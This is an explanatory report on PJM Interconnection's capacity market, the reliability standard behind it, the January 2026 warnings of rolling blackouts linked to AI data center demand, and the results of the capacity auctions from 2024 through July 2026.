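# Why new power plants in PJM lag AI data center demand, and what rolling blackouts would involve

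## How PJM secures enough power plants

PJM Interconnection is a non-profit company that operates the largest power grid in the United States. It coordinates electricity for more than 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois, and in Washington, D.C. The region also has the largest concentration of data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. Data centers' demand for power is growing faster than developers are opening power plants, and the gap has led to warnings of rolling blackouts, which are deliberate power cuts that move from one area to another while supply is short.

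PJM began as a "power pool", through which neighboring utilities shared electricity for decades. According to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) page *What is PJM and what does it do?*, the name comes from Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, the original core of the pool. In 2002 PJM became the country's first fully functioning regional transmission organization, an independent body that runs the grid for many utilities.

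### What PJM controls

PJM directs the operation of the high-voltage lines, runs the wholesale markets where power plants sell, and plans new lines up to 15 years ahead. It owns no lines or plants and has no retail customers, according to PJM's *Fact Sheet for Policymakers* (2024). PJM compares itself to air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft they don't own.

Federal law divides the remaining powers between FERC and the states. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that FERC oversees wholesale power sales and PJM's market rules, while the states decide where plants can be built, which permits they need and what households pay. Private developers and utilities decide whether to propose a plant. PJM "does not have the authority to direct the building of generation", according to its *FAQ*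 (2026) on regional planning.

PJM cannot turn data centers away either. A company that wants to connect one applies to the local utility, which studies the connection and sets the terms and schedule. PJM has no connection process of its own for electricity users, according to its *Large Load Additions Pre-CIFP Education* (2025), a training presentation for members. Utilities generally must serve whoever asks, and PJM compares a data center to a newly built home, whose owner expects the power to be on. PJM reviews the data center projects that utilities report, adds them to its demand forecast, and tries to secure enough supply for the total, but it cannot order anyone to build power plants.

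Until the 1990s, utilities in the region owned their plants, and each had to show two years ahead that it would have enough capacity. Several states then separated plant ownership from power delivery so that independent companies could compete to generate power. Most of the retail suppliers that took over the obligation owned no plants, so they needed somewhere to buy capacity. PJM opened a daily capacity market in 1999, but prices stayed near zero, too low to pay for new plants. In 2007, PJM replaced that market with the present auction.

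New Jersey doubted from the start that a price that changes every year would persuade anyone to finance a power plant. In 2011 the state passed a law requiring its utilities to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 megawatts of new capacity. According to Lahvis and colleagues, federal courts struck it down in 2013 and 2014 because the contracts in effect set a wholesale price, which only FERC may do. The Supreme Court ruled the same way on a similar Maryland program in 2016. States may still pay for new plants, as long as the payment does not depend on the plant selling its capacity in PJM's auction.

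### Energy and capacity

Electricity supply has to equal demand at every moment because the wires store almost none. When customers draw more than plants deliver, the spinning generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops. Protective equipment may then disconnect plants to prevent damage to them, which makes the shortage worse. CAPS (2024), an association of state consumer advocates in the PJM region, lists power outages, generation failures and equipment damage among the consequences of an imbalance. If plants cannot supply more, demand has to be reduced. The last resort is load-shedding, in which PJM orders utilities to disconnect customers.

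A plant can therefore sell two things, energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity it delivers over time, measured in megawatt-hours. Capacity is its ability to deliver electricity at a given moment, measured in megawatts, and one megawatt is roughly enough for 800 homes. A 100-megawatt plant that runs at full power for ten hours produces 1,000 megawatt-hours. If it stands idle, it produces no energy but still has 100 megawatts of capacity. PJM's *Capacity Market (RPM)* compares capacity to parking at a shopping mall, where the owner builds enough spaces for the busiest day of the year even though many are empty the rest of the time.

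PJM pays for capacity by the megawatt-day. At a price of $300, a plant with 100 megawatts to sell earns $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year, whether or not it runs. In return, it must deliver power when PJM needs it, and it owes a penalty if it fails to in a defined emergency.

Most commodities are sold without a separate capacity payment. *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (Graf 2026), by PJM's chief economist, gives two reasons why electricity has needed one. First, most customers pay flat rates instead of the wholesale price, so a high wholesale price during a shortage gives them no reason to cut back and cannot bring demand down to supply. Second, electricity flows according to physics regardless of contracts, so a supplier that arranged plenty of power in advance shares the cuts in a shortage with one that arranged too little. Each supplier is therefore tempted to leave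 the expense to the others. Energy prices are also capped, and some plants run so rarely that energy sales alone cannot keep them open. Economists call the shortfall "missing money", and PJM designed the capacity payment to cover it.

### How much capacity is enough

PJM plans for enough supply that shortfalls occur on no more than one day in ten years on average. Each day with a shortfall counts the same, no matter how long the shortfall lasts or how much power is missing.

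To work out how much spare capacity this standard requires, PJM uses a computer model to simulate 40,300 years based on 31 years of actual weather. For each hour, the model compares demand with the capacity of the plants still available after breakdowns. It adjusts the amount of spare capacity until shortfalls occur on an average of 0.1 days a year. That spare capacity, as a percentage of forecast peak demand, is the reserve margin. It allows for plant breakdowns and forecast errors. For the 2028/2029 delivery year, which runs from June 2028 through May 2029, the calculated reserve margin is 20%.

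Some types of power plants are more dependable in a crisis than others. Gas plants can lose their fuel supply in a cold snap, batteries run down, and solar panels produce nothing after dark. PJM therefore gives each type of plant a capacity rating, the percentage of its full size that counts as dependable. Lahvis and colleagues give the example of batteries that can discharge for eight hours. The batteries' rating is 70% if adding 100 megawatts of them reduces the expected amount of undelivered electricity as much as adding 70 megawatts of hypothetical capacity that never fails. No type of plant reaches 100%. A plant's full size multiplied by its rating is its accredited capacity, the only capacity it may sell in the auction.

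The reliability requirement is the total accredited capacity that PJM needs to meet the one-in-ten standard. PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) start from a forecast peak of 165,954 megawatts. A 20% reserve margin raises that to about 199,100 megawatts of power plants, counted at full size. The average rating is about 78%, so the requirement is 156,013 megawatts of accredited capacity. This is lower than the forecast peak only because it counts plants at their accredited capacity rather than their full size.

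The requirement can also change for reasons other than demand. In PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026), the forecast peak is 3.6% higher than a year earlier, but the requirement is only 1.7% higher because the factor that combines reserve margin and average rating fell from 0.940 to about 0.923.

Critics of the standard point out that its exact origin in papers of the 1940s is unclear, and that it measures how often shortfalls happen but not how large or long they are. Some economists suspect that it requires more reliability than customers would choose to pay for. The model behind the standard is also disputed. Much of the winter risk it estimates reflects the 2014 polar vortex and Winter Storm Elliott in 2022, when many gas plants failed. PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, argues that those failures may no longer be a fair guide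 because PJM now calls plants into service earlier when bad weather approaches. PJM replies that there is too little evidence that the problem has gone away. E3, a consulting firm that PJM hired, judged the rating model "fit-for-purpose" but listed improvements. If the market monitor is right, the requirement is probably somewhat too high, and any shortage measured against it looks worse than it is.

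### The capacity auction

PJM buys most of its capacity in one main auction for each delivery year, normally held about three years ahead, and adjusts the amount in smaller auctions later. Utilities that still have a monopoly on supply in their area may opt out if their own plants and contracts cover their whole need.

Households do not bid for capacity, so PJM draws a demand curve on their behalf, which shows how much it will pay for each quantity. The curve is based on the cost of a new gas-fired combustion turbine, a type of plant that runs mainly when demand is high. The maximum price is 115% of the revenue such a plant would need, minus 75% of what it could expect to earn from energy and related services, but no less than 20% of the revenue needed. PJM pays the maximum when it can get only 99% of the requirement or less. The price then slopes down to half the maximum at 101.5% and to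 zero at 106%. The gradual slope prevents small changes in supply from causing extreme changes in price, and it lets PJM buy somewhat more than the requirement when capacity is cheap.

Owners of nearly all existing plants must then submit offers, so that they cannot create a shortage by holding plants back. If an owner is large enough to push up the price, PJM caps its offers at roughly the costs it would save by closing the plant, minus the plant's expected earnings from selling energy. Developers may offer unfinished plants. Companies that sell demand response, a promise by customers to use less electricity when PJM asks, may also submit offers but do not have to.

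PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues until the quantity meets the demand curve. Every accepted seller receives the same price, although an area that cannot import enough electricity over its power lines can have a higher one. Abe Silverman, a former general counsel of New Jersey's utility regulator, said on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast episode *How PJM Is Grappling With Data Center Power Demand* that a high price in Baltimore, for example, should draw investors to build there. Retail suppliers pay for the capacity according to their customers' share of forecast peak demand and pass the cost on in electricity bills.

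A teaching example by PJM shows what happens when supply falls short. The requirement is 145,500 megawatts, and sellers offer only 143,000. The maximum price is $500 per megawatt-day. With the percentages now in force, the curve would look like this:

| Accredited capacity available | Share of requirement | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|---|
| 144,045 MW or less | 99% or less | $500 |
| 145,500 MW | 100% | $400 |
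| 147,683 MW | 101.5% | $250 |
| 154,230 MW or more | 106% or more | $0 |

At 143,000 megawatts the price reaches $500, as it would at 130,000. PJM buys everything offered up to that price and is still 2,500 megawatts short. The high price is meant to attract more plants for later years, but it cannot add any in time for this one.

Since the auction for 2026/2027, a temporary price cap and floor approved by FERC have overridden parts of the curve. For 2029/2030, the cap is $337.83 and the floor is $181.91. The cap protects customers from still higher bills, but it also limits how much developers considering a new plant could earn during a shortage.

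### What a shortfall means

A shortfall in the auction means that PJM expects to miss the one-in-ten standard, so the risk of load-shedding rises. Blackouts are still not certain, because the shortfall reduces the reserve above forecast peak demand. The July 2026 auction left PJM with plants whose combined full capacity was 14.7% above that peak, against a target of 20%. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) describes this as operating with "slimmer reserves" and more risk. Such a reserve may well be enough on an ordinary hot day. It may not be enough when extreme weather drives demand above the forecast while an unusual number of plants break down, but even then PJM has emergency measures to try before it orders power cuts.

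The shortfall is also a forecast, and it shrinks if data centers arrive later than utilities expect. The forecast is still disputed. Howland (2026) reported in November, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*, that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM to delay its next auction, planned for December 2026, until it had removed data centers from the forecast.

If the demand does arrive, closing the gap permanently will take new plants, and each must go through a long process. The developer applies to PJM to connect and joins the interconnection queue, the line of proposed plants waiting for study. PJM studies how the plant would affect the grid and which upgrades it would require, and the developer pays for the studies, according to PJM's *Planning for the Future*. The two sides can then sign an interconnection agreement, the contract that lets the plant connect.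 The developer also needs a site, state and local permits, financing, and equipment such as turbines. Construction follows, along with any upgrades to the lines of the transmission owner, the utility that owns the local grid. After testing, the plant can start operating. Many projects stop partway. In late 2025, projects totaling about 57,000 megawatts had clearance to connect but were not yet running.

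Graf estimates that a new power plant now takes four years at best and often six or more, while a data center can connect in two or three. When PJM designed its auction, developers could build a plant in about three years, which was roughly the notice the auction gave them, but the July 2026 auction gave them 23 months' notice.

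## The January 2026 warnings and the causes they named

The risk of blackouts in PJM became national news in mid-January 2026, a month after PJM's December 2025 auction fell short of the reliability requirement. The Wall Street Journal ran an article with a headline about "too many data centers", and other outlets soon summarized it. According to Slashdot's *America's Biggest Power Grid Operator Has an AI Problem* (2026), posted on January 13, data centers in Northern Virginia were using electricity at an unprecedented rate while older power plants were going out of service faster than companies could build new ones. In a heat wave or a deep freeze, demand could reach the limit of what the remaining plants can produce, forcing PJM to order rolling blackouts. PJM forecast that demand would grow 4.8% a year for ten years, and data center developers had asked Dominion Energy, Virginia's largest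 utility, for more than 40,000 megawatts.

Blackouts became more prominent as the story spread. The Wall Street Journal's subheading, reprinted by the newsletter Ben's Bites, was about demand that "threatens to max out generation capacity" and customers' anger at higher rates. The Independent's headline was *East coast could soon get rolling blackouts during summer because data centers* (2026), although PJM's territory leaves out New York and New England, and the article also mentions winter freezes. It recalls the Texas outages of February 2021, when more than 200 people died. Newser's *AI Data Centers Strain Nation's Largest Power Grid* (2026), from January 14, says more modestly that plant closures were "raising the prospect" of blackouts.

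A week later, Jennifer Hiller, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had been investigating PJM, was more cautious still in *The Power Grid's AI Problem* (2026), an episode of the newspaper's podcast The Journal. She said the risk of blackouts was rising but lay in a small number of very hot or very cold hours each year. She found their likelihood hard to predict and did not think the region was entering an era of blackouts.

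### Mark Christie's earlier warnings

All three summaries quote Mark Christie, a former chairman of FERC, who said that the danger had once been "on the horizon" but that now "the reliability risk is across the street".

Christie regulated utilities in Virginia for 17 years and served as president of the organization of PJM's state regulators. He then spent four and a half years at FERC, finishing as chairman. President Trump declined to renominate him, and he led his last meeting on July 24, 2025, according to Axios (2025). By January 2026 he was out of office and had been giving much the same warning for almost three years.

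The phrase about the horizon goes back to May 4, 2023, when Christie told a Senate committee that the country was "heading for a reliability crisis" and that the threat was "looming on the horizon" (Christie, 2023, *Opening Statement of Mark C. Christie*). His main concern was the early closure of dispatchable plants, which operators can turn up when they need more power. He cited PJM's chief executive at the time, Manu Asthana, who thought the region was likely to lose 40,000 megawatts of plants by 2030 while demand grew by 13,000 megawatts. On those figures, PJM would need about 53,000 megawatts of new capacity just to keep the same amount in reserve.

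Most projects in the interconnection queue were wind and solar, which provide less dependable capacity per megawatt than coal, gas or nuclear plants. Christie argued that connecting all of them would not solve the problem. He blamed the design of the capacity markets and the lawsuits that had stopped new gas pipelines, and he did not mention data centers. In June he repeated the warning to a House subcommittee in a second *Opening Statement of Mark C. Christie* (2023) and spoke of "potentially catastrophic consequences". The Independent's paraphrase, that Christie used to believe the threat was distant, understates his earlier concern.

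By 2025 Christie was describing the danger as much closer. In a May news release (FERC, 2025), he said the country was losing dispatchable plants at an unsustainable pace without adding enough equivalent capacity. He told reporters that month that "the arithmetic just doesn't work" (Bloomberg Law, *FERC Chairman Christie Adds to Concerns Over Summer Power Supply*, 2025). At a FERC conference in June, he also pointed to the "astronomical" rise in demand forecasts, which he attributed mainly to data centers, especially those running AI, and said the crisis was now "right on our doorstep" (Christie, *Mark C. Christie Chairman opening statement*, 2025). After a heat wave later that month, he said grid operators had been running generators due for maintenance, Energy Central reported.

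At his last FERC meeting, in July 2025, Christie said that the threat was "not on the future horizon. It is now here" (Camacho, 2025, *FERC chair signs off with warning*). His phrase six months later, "across the street", was if anything milder, so it is not evidence that the risk had grown since that meeting, though it does show how far his view had moved since 2023.

As evidence, he said in July that PJM's latest auction had fallen short of the reliability requirement, for what he understood to be the first time. He qualified this in a speech in Philadelphia on September 22, which Bacon's Rebellion published as *PJM Technical Conference* (2025). PJM had met the requirement, he said, but only by counting plants owned by utilities outside the auction.

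Christie has also long criticized the way PJM buys capacity. In both 2023 statements he called capacity markets "administrative constructs" rather than real markets. That year he also wrote of "endless Rube Goldberg tinkering" with their details. He later cited that opinion in FERC's *Docket No. ER25-2002-000*, where he dissented from the approval of another PJM proposal because he thought it weakened market incentives and left consumers with the reliability risk. In March 2025 he said that FERC had to examine whether capacity markets were encouraging new construction at all, according to S&P Global's *CERAWEEK* (2025).

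Christie's explanation for the tight supply has shifted. At the June 2025 conference, he asked whether PJM could satisfy both states that want to keep coal, gas and nuclear plants and states that want to replace them with wind and solar. In the September speech, he called the root cause political. He argued that PJM acts as a regional government for the grid, but voters don't elect its managers and states have too little say in its rules. After the December auction, he wrote on LinkedIn that the "fundamental problem" was data center demand, which was growing far beyond any realistic amount of new generation, according to Utility Dive. These explanations can all be partly right, but they call for different remedies. Christie's long record is therefore a better reason to trust his warning that supply is tight than to trust any one of his explanations.

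### The causes named in the coverage

The most prominent cause was demand from data centers. Hiller explained that electricity use across much of the country had stayed flat for about 20 years, partly because buildings and lighting became more efficient, so the industry was not used to growth. A single large data center can now draw 1,000 megawatts or more, roughly as much as 800,000 homes.

Joseph Bowring, who heads PJM's independent market monitor, linked data centers to blackouts most directly. When he asked FERC in November 2025 to stop PJM from connecting data centers it could not supply, he wrote that without action PJM would be "allocating blackouts rather than ensuring reliability". The newspapers printed the remark two months later.

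The second cause was the closure of older plants. According to The Independent, the Wall Street Journal attributed the closures to both economic factors and environmental policies. Hiller said PJM used to have more power plants than it needed, which kept prices low, and some owners closed plants that no longer made money. Hiller also said some states with environmental targets wanted to close aging coal and gas plants early.

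Higher prices can persuade an owner to keep an unprofitable plant open, and PJM's chief executive said in March 2025 that they were doing so, according to S&P Global. They have much less effect on a plant that a state requires to close. The January coverage did not include how many megawatts had closed for each reason. Closures may also have already slowed by the time the newspapers described them as outpacing construction.

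Some officials put most of the blame on policy. David LaCerte, a FERC commissioner, said in December 2025 that the Biden administration and some states had "suppressed and vilified" the plants that can run at any hour. He also blamed forced closures of coal plants and a shortage of gas pipelines. Christie had named the pipeline shortage as one of two main causes in 2023, but the January summaries did not mention it.

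Asthana, who left PJM at the end of 2025, named the third cause, siting and permitting. The Independent quoted him as saying that plants would not get built if they "run into a hostile siting and permitting regime". He made the remark months before the January report, at a September 2025 summit in Philadelphia where state leaders had accused PJM of connecting new plants too slowly, according to Utility Dive.

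Asthana answered that PJM had done much of its part by changing its auction and connection rules and cutting its interconnection queue from 200,000 megawatts to about 46,000, while the states still controlled siting and permits. A smaller queue does not mean that more plants were operating, since projects also leave the queue when their developers give up. Press accounts of his remark did not identify any plants that state rules had stopped. He was well placed to know of some, but he was also defending his organization against the officials he was blaming.

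Hiller gave further reasons why construction was slow. Developers faced a wait of four or five years for a gas turbine, and labor and materials had become more expensive. Data center companies also compare several locations before choosing one, so utilities can't be sure where the demand will appear. Investors may hesitate to put billions of dollars into a plant whose customers could go elsewhere. She said price caps also discourage investment. In December, FERC commissioner David Rosner had said that PJM's rules had to overcome "interconnection and financing barriers", and that the region should be able to build five or six large plants in the next few years.

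These delays complicate the explanation given in January. If turbines take four or five years to arrive, easier permits would not produce many gas plants before 2030. Faster turbine deliveries would not persuade investors to build either, if they doubt that the demand will last.

### What PJM, the technology companies and the governors said

David Mills, the chairman of PJM's board, acknowledged "reliability challenges" but said they were "not unsolvable". The Independent gives no date for the remark. According to PJM (2025), Mills worked for many years at Puget Sound Energy, a utility in Washington State, before joining the board in 2021, and the board elected him chairman in June 2025. He also became interim chief executive when Asthana left.

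On January 16, three days after the first summaries appeared, PJM (2026) announced its board's plans for connecting data centers while keeping power reliable and affordable, including 15-year contracts for new power plants and pressure on data centers to go offline when supply is tight. The White House and a group of governors published their own principles the same day. By May, Mills sounded less confident. "The current situation is not tenable", he wrote in a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Biggest US Grid Must Redesign to Cope With AI Boom, CEO Says* (2026). He argued that PJM, as it was then set up, could not both secure enough electricity and protect households from soaring bills. This is consistent with his earlier remark, since a solvable problem can still require a new market design.

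The technology companies objected mainly to PJM's 2025 suggestion to cut power to data centers first in an emergency, unless they built their own generation or joined a demand response program. Amazon, Google and Microsoft argued that this discriminated against data centers and that any shutdowns should be voluntary. Utilities also opposed mandatory cuts, according to Canary Media. The negotiations collapsed in November, so the board had to choose among 12 competing proposals.

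The Data Center Coalition, which represents many of these companies, also rejected the idea that its members had caused the shortage. Hiller reported that the coalition thought the country had invested too little in the grid. Low investment and fast-growing demand could both have contributed. PJM could have had too few new plants for years without anyone noticing, as long as demand stayed flat.

The governors blamed PJM. *PJM CEO to exit at year's end amid political backlash* (Behr, 2025) reported that Democratic governors were already blaming its leadership for rising prices when Asthana announced his resignation in April 2025. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania had filed a complaint in 2024 to cap prices. In a remark that The Independent reported without a date, he called it unacceptable that the nation's largest grid gave customers and their representatives the fewest ways to be heard.

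The complaints came from both parties. Glenn Youngkin, then the Republican governor of Virginia, criticized PJM's demand forecasts and its lack of supply at the Philadelphia summit. Asthana called the criticism "odd" and noted that Virginia does its own planning to ensure it has enough power. Pennsylvania, Virginia and Maryland had all threatened to leave PJM, a complicated step that would need federal approval. Power plant owners opposed the changes the states wanted, according to Sidley's *Governors of PJM States Intensify Pressure on PJM for Reform*.

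### How much weight the warnings can bear

The January coverage is informed opinion. Christie, Asthana and Bowring had each spent years regulating, running or monitoring PJM's markets, and people who disagreed about almost everything else agreed that supply was getting tight. But most of them relied on the same auction results and demand forecasts, so their agreement adds little to that evidence. Each side also tended to blame something that another side controlled.

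The warnings' main weakness is that nobody quoted in the coverage gave a probability or a date for a blackout. A warning that PJM "could" have to cut power in extreme weather is compatible with an annual risk of 1% or 50%, and a summer without blackouts would not refute it.

*PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues* (DiGangi, 2026) describes a later study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator. In the study's worst case, PJM would have power shortfalls on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard. The estimate depends on assumptions about data centers and new plants, which other analysts can examine and change.

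Although the January warnings contain no such estimate, they rest on several claims that records can test:

| Claim in the January coverage | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Data centers will drive demand growth of nearly 5% a year for a decade | Later forecasts, and the number of data centers that actually connect |
| Plants are closing faster than new ones open | Openings and closures each year, measured in accredited capacity |
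| Economics and environmental policy caused the closures | The reason for each closure, and whether owners reversed their plans when prices rose |
| Hostile siting and permitting rules keep plants from being built | The reasons why projects with permission to connect have not started operating |
| Price caps discourage new plants | Developers' offers and investment decisions before and after the cap |
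| Extreme heat or cold could force rolling blackouts | PJM's remaining reserves and emergency measures during recent heat waves and cold snaps |

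## Capacity auction results since 2024

PJM's capacity auctions are the most direct test of whether supply is running short, because sellers commit specific plants. In the July 2024 auction, the price in most of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day. All three auctions since then have cleared at the temporary price cap, and in the two latest, PJM fell far short of its reliability requirement.

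PJM's reports on the five auctions give these results, in megawatts of accredited capacity:

| Delivery year | Auction date | Price per megawatt-day | Bought in the auction | Total with self-supplying utilities | Reliability requirement | Surplus or shortfall | Reserve margin (target) | New plants and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | December 2022, rerun in 2024 | $28.92 | 147,479 | – | 132,056 (auction areas only) | +7,754 | 20.4% (14.7%) | 502 |
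| 2025/2026 | July 2024 | $269.92 | 135,684 | – | 144,450 | about +900 | 18.5% (17.8%) | 864 |
| 2026/2027 | July 2025 | $329.17 | 134,205 | 146,244 | 146,105 | +139 | 18.9% (19.1%) | 2,669 |
| 2027/2028 | December 2025 | $333.44 | 134,478 | 145,777 | 152,400 | −6,623 | 14.8% (20.0%) | 774 |
| 2028/2029 | July 2026 | $325.00 | 138,318 | 149,182 | 156,013 | −6,831 | 14.7% (20.0%) | 525 |

The 2024/2025 figures are hard to compare with later ones. The requirement covers only the areas that buy through the auction, and PJM was still using an older rating method that counted most plants at closer to their full size. The purchases include 7,669 megawatts of energy efficiency for 2024/2025 and 1,460 megawatts for 2025/2026. PJM does not count efficiency toward the requirement and no longer buys it. The surplus of 7,754 megawatts excludes efficiency, and the 900 megawatts for 2025/2026 is an estimate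 from the reserve margins.

### From surplus to shortage

In the auction for 2024/2025, about 8,500 megawatts of plants and demand response went unsold. But supply was already tight in a few areas. On the southern Delmarva Peninsula, it fell short of the local requirement and the price reached $426.17, according to PJM's *2024/2025 RPM Base Residual Auction Results*.

In the next auction, only 21 megawatts of year-round capacity went unsold, plus some winter-only capacity that PJM could not pair with summer-only offers. According to PJM's *2025/2026 Base Residual Auction Report* (2024), the forecast peak had risen by 3,243 megawatts, while the capacity available in the region, measured at plants' full rated output, had fallen by 6,524 megawatts. Some plants had closed or were about to, some owners were selling their capacity outside PJM, and others had given up their plants' status as capacity.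 The loss of supply therefore mattered at least as much as that year's growth in demand.

Total capacity charges rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Part of the increase came from Dominion Energy's territory, which had previously supplied its own capacity and was now buying it through the auction. Customers pay less than these totals because suppliers that own plants or have contracts do not pay the auction price for all of their capacity.

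For 2026/2027, PJM exceeded its requirement by 139 megawatts, less than 0.1%, even though its reserve margin was slightly below target. This was mainly because self-supplying utilities had committed about 350 megawatts more than they had to, which PJM counts in the total but not in the reserve margin. In the areas that depend on the auction, PJM bought 134,311 megawatts, including reductions by customers who automatically cut their use when prices rise. It needed 134,520, according to *27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025). Christie was therefore right that PJM had met the requirement only by counting plants outside the auction.

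### The two shortfalls

PJM acknowledged that the December 2025 auction was the first to miss the requirement for the whole grid since it created the auction in 2007. The shortfall was 6,623 megawatts. PJM sometimes reports it as 6,517 because it subtracts 106.5 megawatts of demand from price-responsive customers from the requirement.

On that second basis, a surplus of 139 megawatts had turned into a shortfall of 6,517, a change of 6,656 megawatts. The requirement rose by 6,295 megawatts, about 95% of the change, and supply fell by about 360.

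Most of the rise in the requirement came from a 5,250-megawatt increase in forecast peak demand, which added about 4,800 megawatts. The other 1,500 megawatts came from a higher target reserve margin and a small increase in the average capacity rating. According to the electricity supplier NRG (2025), data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 megawatts of the increase in forecast demand. On these figures, new data centers in the forecast explain about 70% of the move from surplus to shortfall.

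Supply looks steadier in this comparison than it was. PJM had begun to require demand response to be available at all hours, and in return it raised demand response's rating from 69% to 92%. The higher rating added almost 1,800 megawatts without any new customers signing up. Without it, supply would have fallen by about 2,100 megawatts.

A rough check using PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) suggests that owners holding plants back or asking too much caused only part of the shortfall. About 810 megawatts went unsold because their offers were above the price cap, and another 809 were never offered although the rules required it. If PJM had bought all of this, it would still have been about 5,000 megawatts short. PJM also simulated the auction without the cap, using the same offers. The price would have risen to $529.80 in most of the region, but PJM would have bought only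 about 800 megawatts more.

The reserve margin for 2027/2028 was 14.4% in the areas that buy through the auction and 14.8% for the whole grid, which includes utilities that supply themselves. PJM revised the whole-grid figure to 14.9% in July 2026. Sources disagree about the margin. PJM's auction report gives both original numbers, but its summary wrongly lists 14.8% as the result for the auction areas. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026) uses 14.4%. The whole-grid figure is more useful for judging blackout risk because all of these plants and customers share the same grid.

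In July 2026 the requirement rose by another 3,613 megawatts and total supply by 3,405, leaving PJM 6,831 megawatts short. Higher demand accounted for only about 1,300 megawatts of the rise in the requirement. The rest came from higher capacity ratings, which increase both the requirement and the accredited capacity of existing plants.

The ratings also explain most of the apparent growth in supply. Measured at full size, sellers offered only 528 megawatts more than in the previous auction. Coal offers fell by 3,541 megawatts of accredited capacity, mainly because of planned closures, while gas offers rose by 5,550. PJM attributes the gas increase largely to better ratings, plants that had switched to gas, and plants returning after an exemption from the previous auction. At full size, the shortfall rose only slightly, from 8,526 to 8,716 megawatts.

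Between 2024/2025 and 2028/2029, PJM's reserve margin fell by 5.7 percentage points and its target rose by 5.3, so almost half of the change from a large surplus to a large shortfall came from the higher target. The 14.7% reserve margin for 2028/2029 would have exactly met the 2024/2025 target. PJM raised the target after changing how it estimates the risk that many plants will fail together, an estimate the market monitor disputes.

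Under PJM's rules, a result more than one percentage point below the target triggers an investigation, and three such results in a row trigger an extra auction to buy backup capacity. The next regular auction could produce the third. NRG's *Special Market Update* (2026) gave the auction's date as December 9, 2026, but ratepayer advocates have since asked for a delay.

PJM's investigation of the December 2025 shortfall also found that the region's baseload plants, which are meant to run around the clock, had less accredited capacity than the lowest hourly demand PJM expected in 2027/2028. Data centers raise that minimum because they use power day and night.

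### The auctions without data centers

The market monitor has estimated how much data centers contributed to the higher prices. It subtracts the demand of existing and expected data centers from PJM's peak demand forecast, which lowers the quantity PJM needs to buy, and recalculates the auction results with everything else unchanged. It attributes the difference between the actual and recalculated charges to data centers.

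| Delivery year | Data center demand in the forecast | Charges attributed to data centers | Share of all charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/2026 | 7,927 MW | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/2027 | 11,993 MW | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/2028 | 17,071 MW | about $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/2029 | – | $6.3 billion | 38% |
| All four | – | $29.4 billion | 46% |

The demand figures come from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). The cost for 2025/2026 comes from S&P Global (2026), and the cost for 2026/2027 comes from the market monitor's annual report (Monitoring Analytics, 2026). Bowring gave Utility Dive the estimate for the latest auction and the total for all four. The figure for 2027/2028 is that total minus the other three.

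The cost attributed to data centers fell while forecast data center demand more than doubled. The price cap is the most likely reason, since it kept actual charges from rising further. The monitor estimated that the cap saved customers $3.2 billion in the 2026/2027 auction and $9.9 billion in the 2027/2028 auction, according to two Utility Dive reports. The falling share therefore doesn't show that data centers have become less important.

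Monitoring Analytics (2026) found that capacity made up 17.1% of the wholesale cost of power in the first half of 2026, while energy made up 63.5%. Capacity costs had tripled in a year, but the monitor noted that not all of the increase came from data centers.

In a June 2025 passage quoted by the American Public Power Association, the monitor nevertheless wrote that the tight supply and high prices would not have occurred "but for data center growth, both actual and forecast". In January 2026 it called that growth the "primary reason" for the market's condition, according to Maize's *Ebbs and flows amid the AI deluge*.

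Arithmetic supports the first claim for 2027/2028. Removing 17,071 megawatts of data centers from the forecast would have lowered the requirement by roughly 15,800 megawatts, more than twice the shortfall. About 13,000 of those 17,071 megawatts are demand that PJM added on top of the trend in past electricity use, and removing only that part would also have left a surplus.

The calculation is good evidence that the plants on offer could have served all customers other than data centers. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without data centers, because it assumes that power plant owners would have made the same offers. With less demand and lower prices, some owners would probably have closed plants that they kept open, and some developers would have canceled upgrades. Supply would then have been smaller and prices higher than in the recalculated auction. Customers would therefore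 probably have saved less than $29.4 billion if nobody had built or planned the data centers, at least if the price cap had applied in both cases.

A "but for" test also does not identify a single cause, because keeping open enough of the plants that closed over the previous decade would also have prevented the shortfall. The monitor chose to vary data center demand and hold the supply of plants fixed. That is reasonable for deciding who should pay for new demand, but it cannot show why developers failed to meet that demand.

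A recalculated price can also depend heavily on which rules the analyst keeps. In a dispute that did not concern data centers, PJM (2024) objected to the monitor's earlier recalculations, which tested other assumptions about the 2025/2026 auction. PJM argued that under another approach to modeling risk and rating plants, the price would have reached the maximum across the whole grid. It also accused the monitor of ignoring some of its own recent recommendations.

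### How much new supply the higher prices brought

The four auctions since prices jumped have brought in about 4,800 megawatts of new capacity. Slightly more than half came from upgrades to existing or planned plants and the rest from new ones. Between 2025/2026 and 2028/2029, PJM's capacity requirement rose by about 11,600 megawatts, while new plants and upgrades in the last three auctions added less than 4,000.

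Supply showed some sign of responding to the price in July 2025, and PJM (2025) said so in the headline announcing the auction result. New plants and upgrades had tripled to 2,669 megawatts, and owners had withdrawn plans to close about 1,100 megawatts of older plants. Keeping an old plant open is also a response, and it is much faster than building a new one. But new capacity fell to 774 megawatts in the next auction and 525 in the one after, at almost the same price.

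PJM's capacity auctions used to attract far more new capacity at far lower prices, so a high price is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a wave of construction. The auction for 2017/2018 brought in 5,927 megawatts of new plants at $120 per megawatt-day, and the one for 2019/2020 brought in 5,374 megawatts at $100. The July 2026 auction brought in 317 megawatts. The earlier figures would be somewhat smaller under today's ratings, but the change in ratings can't account for most of the difference.

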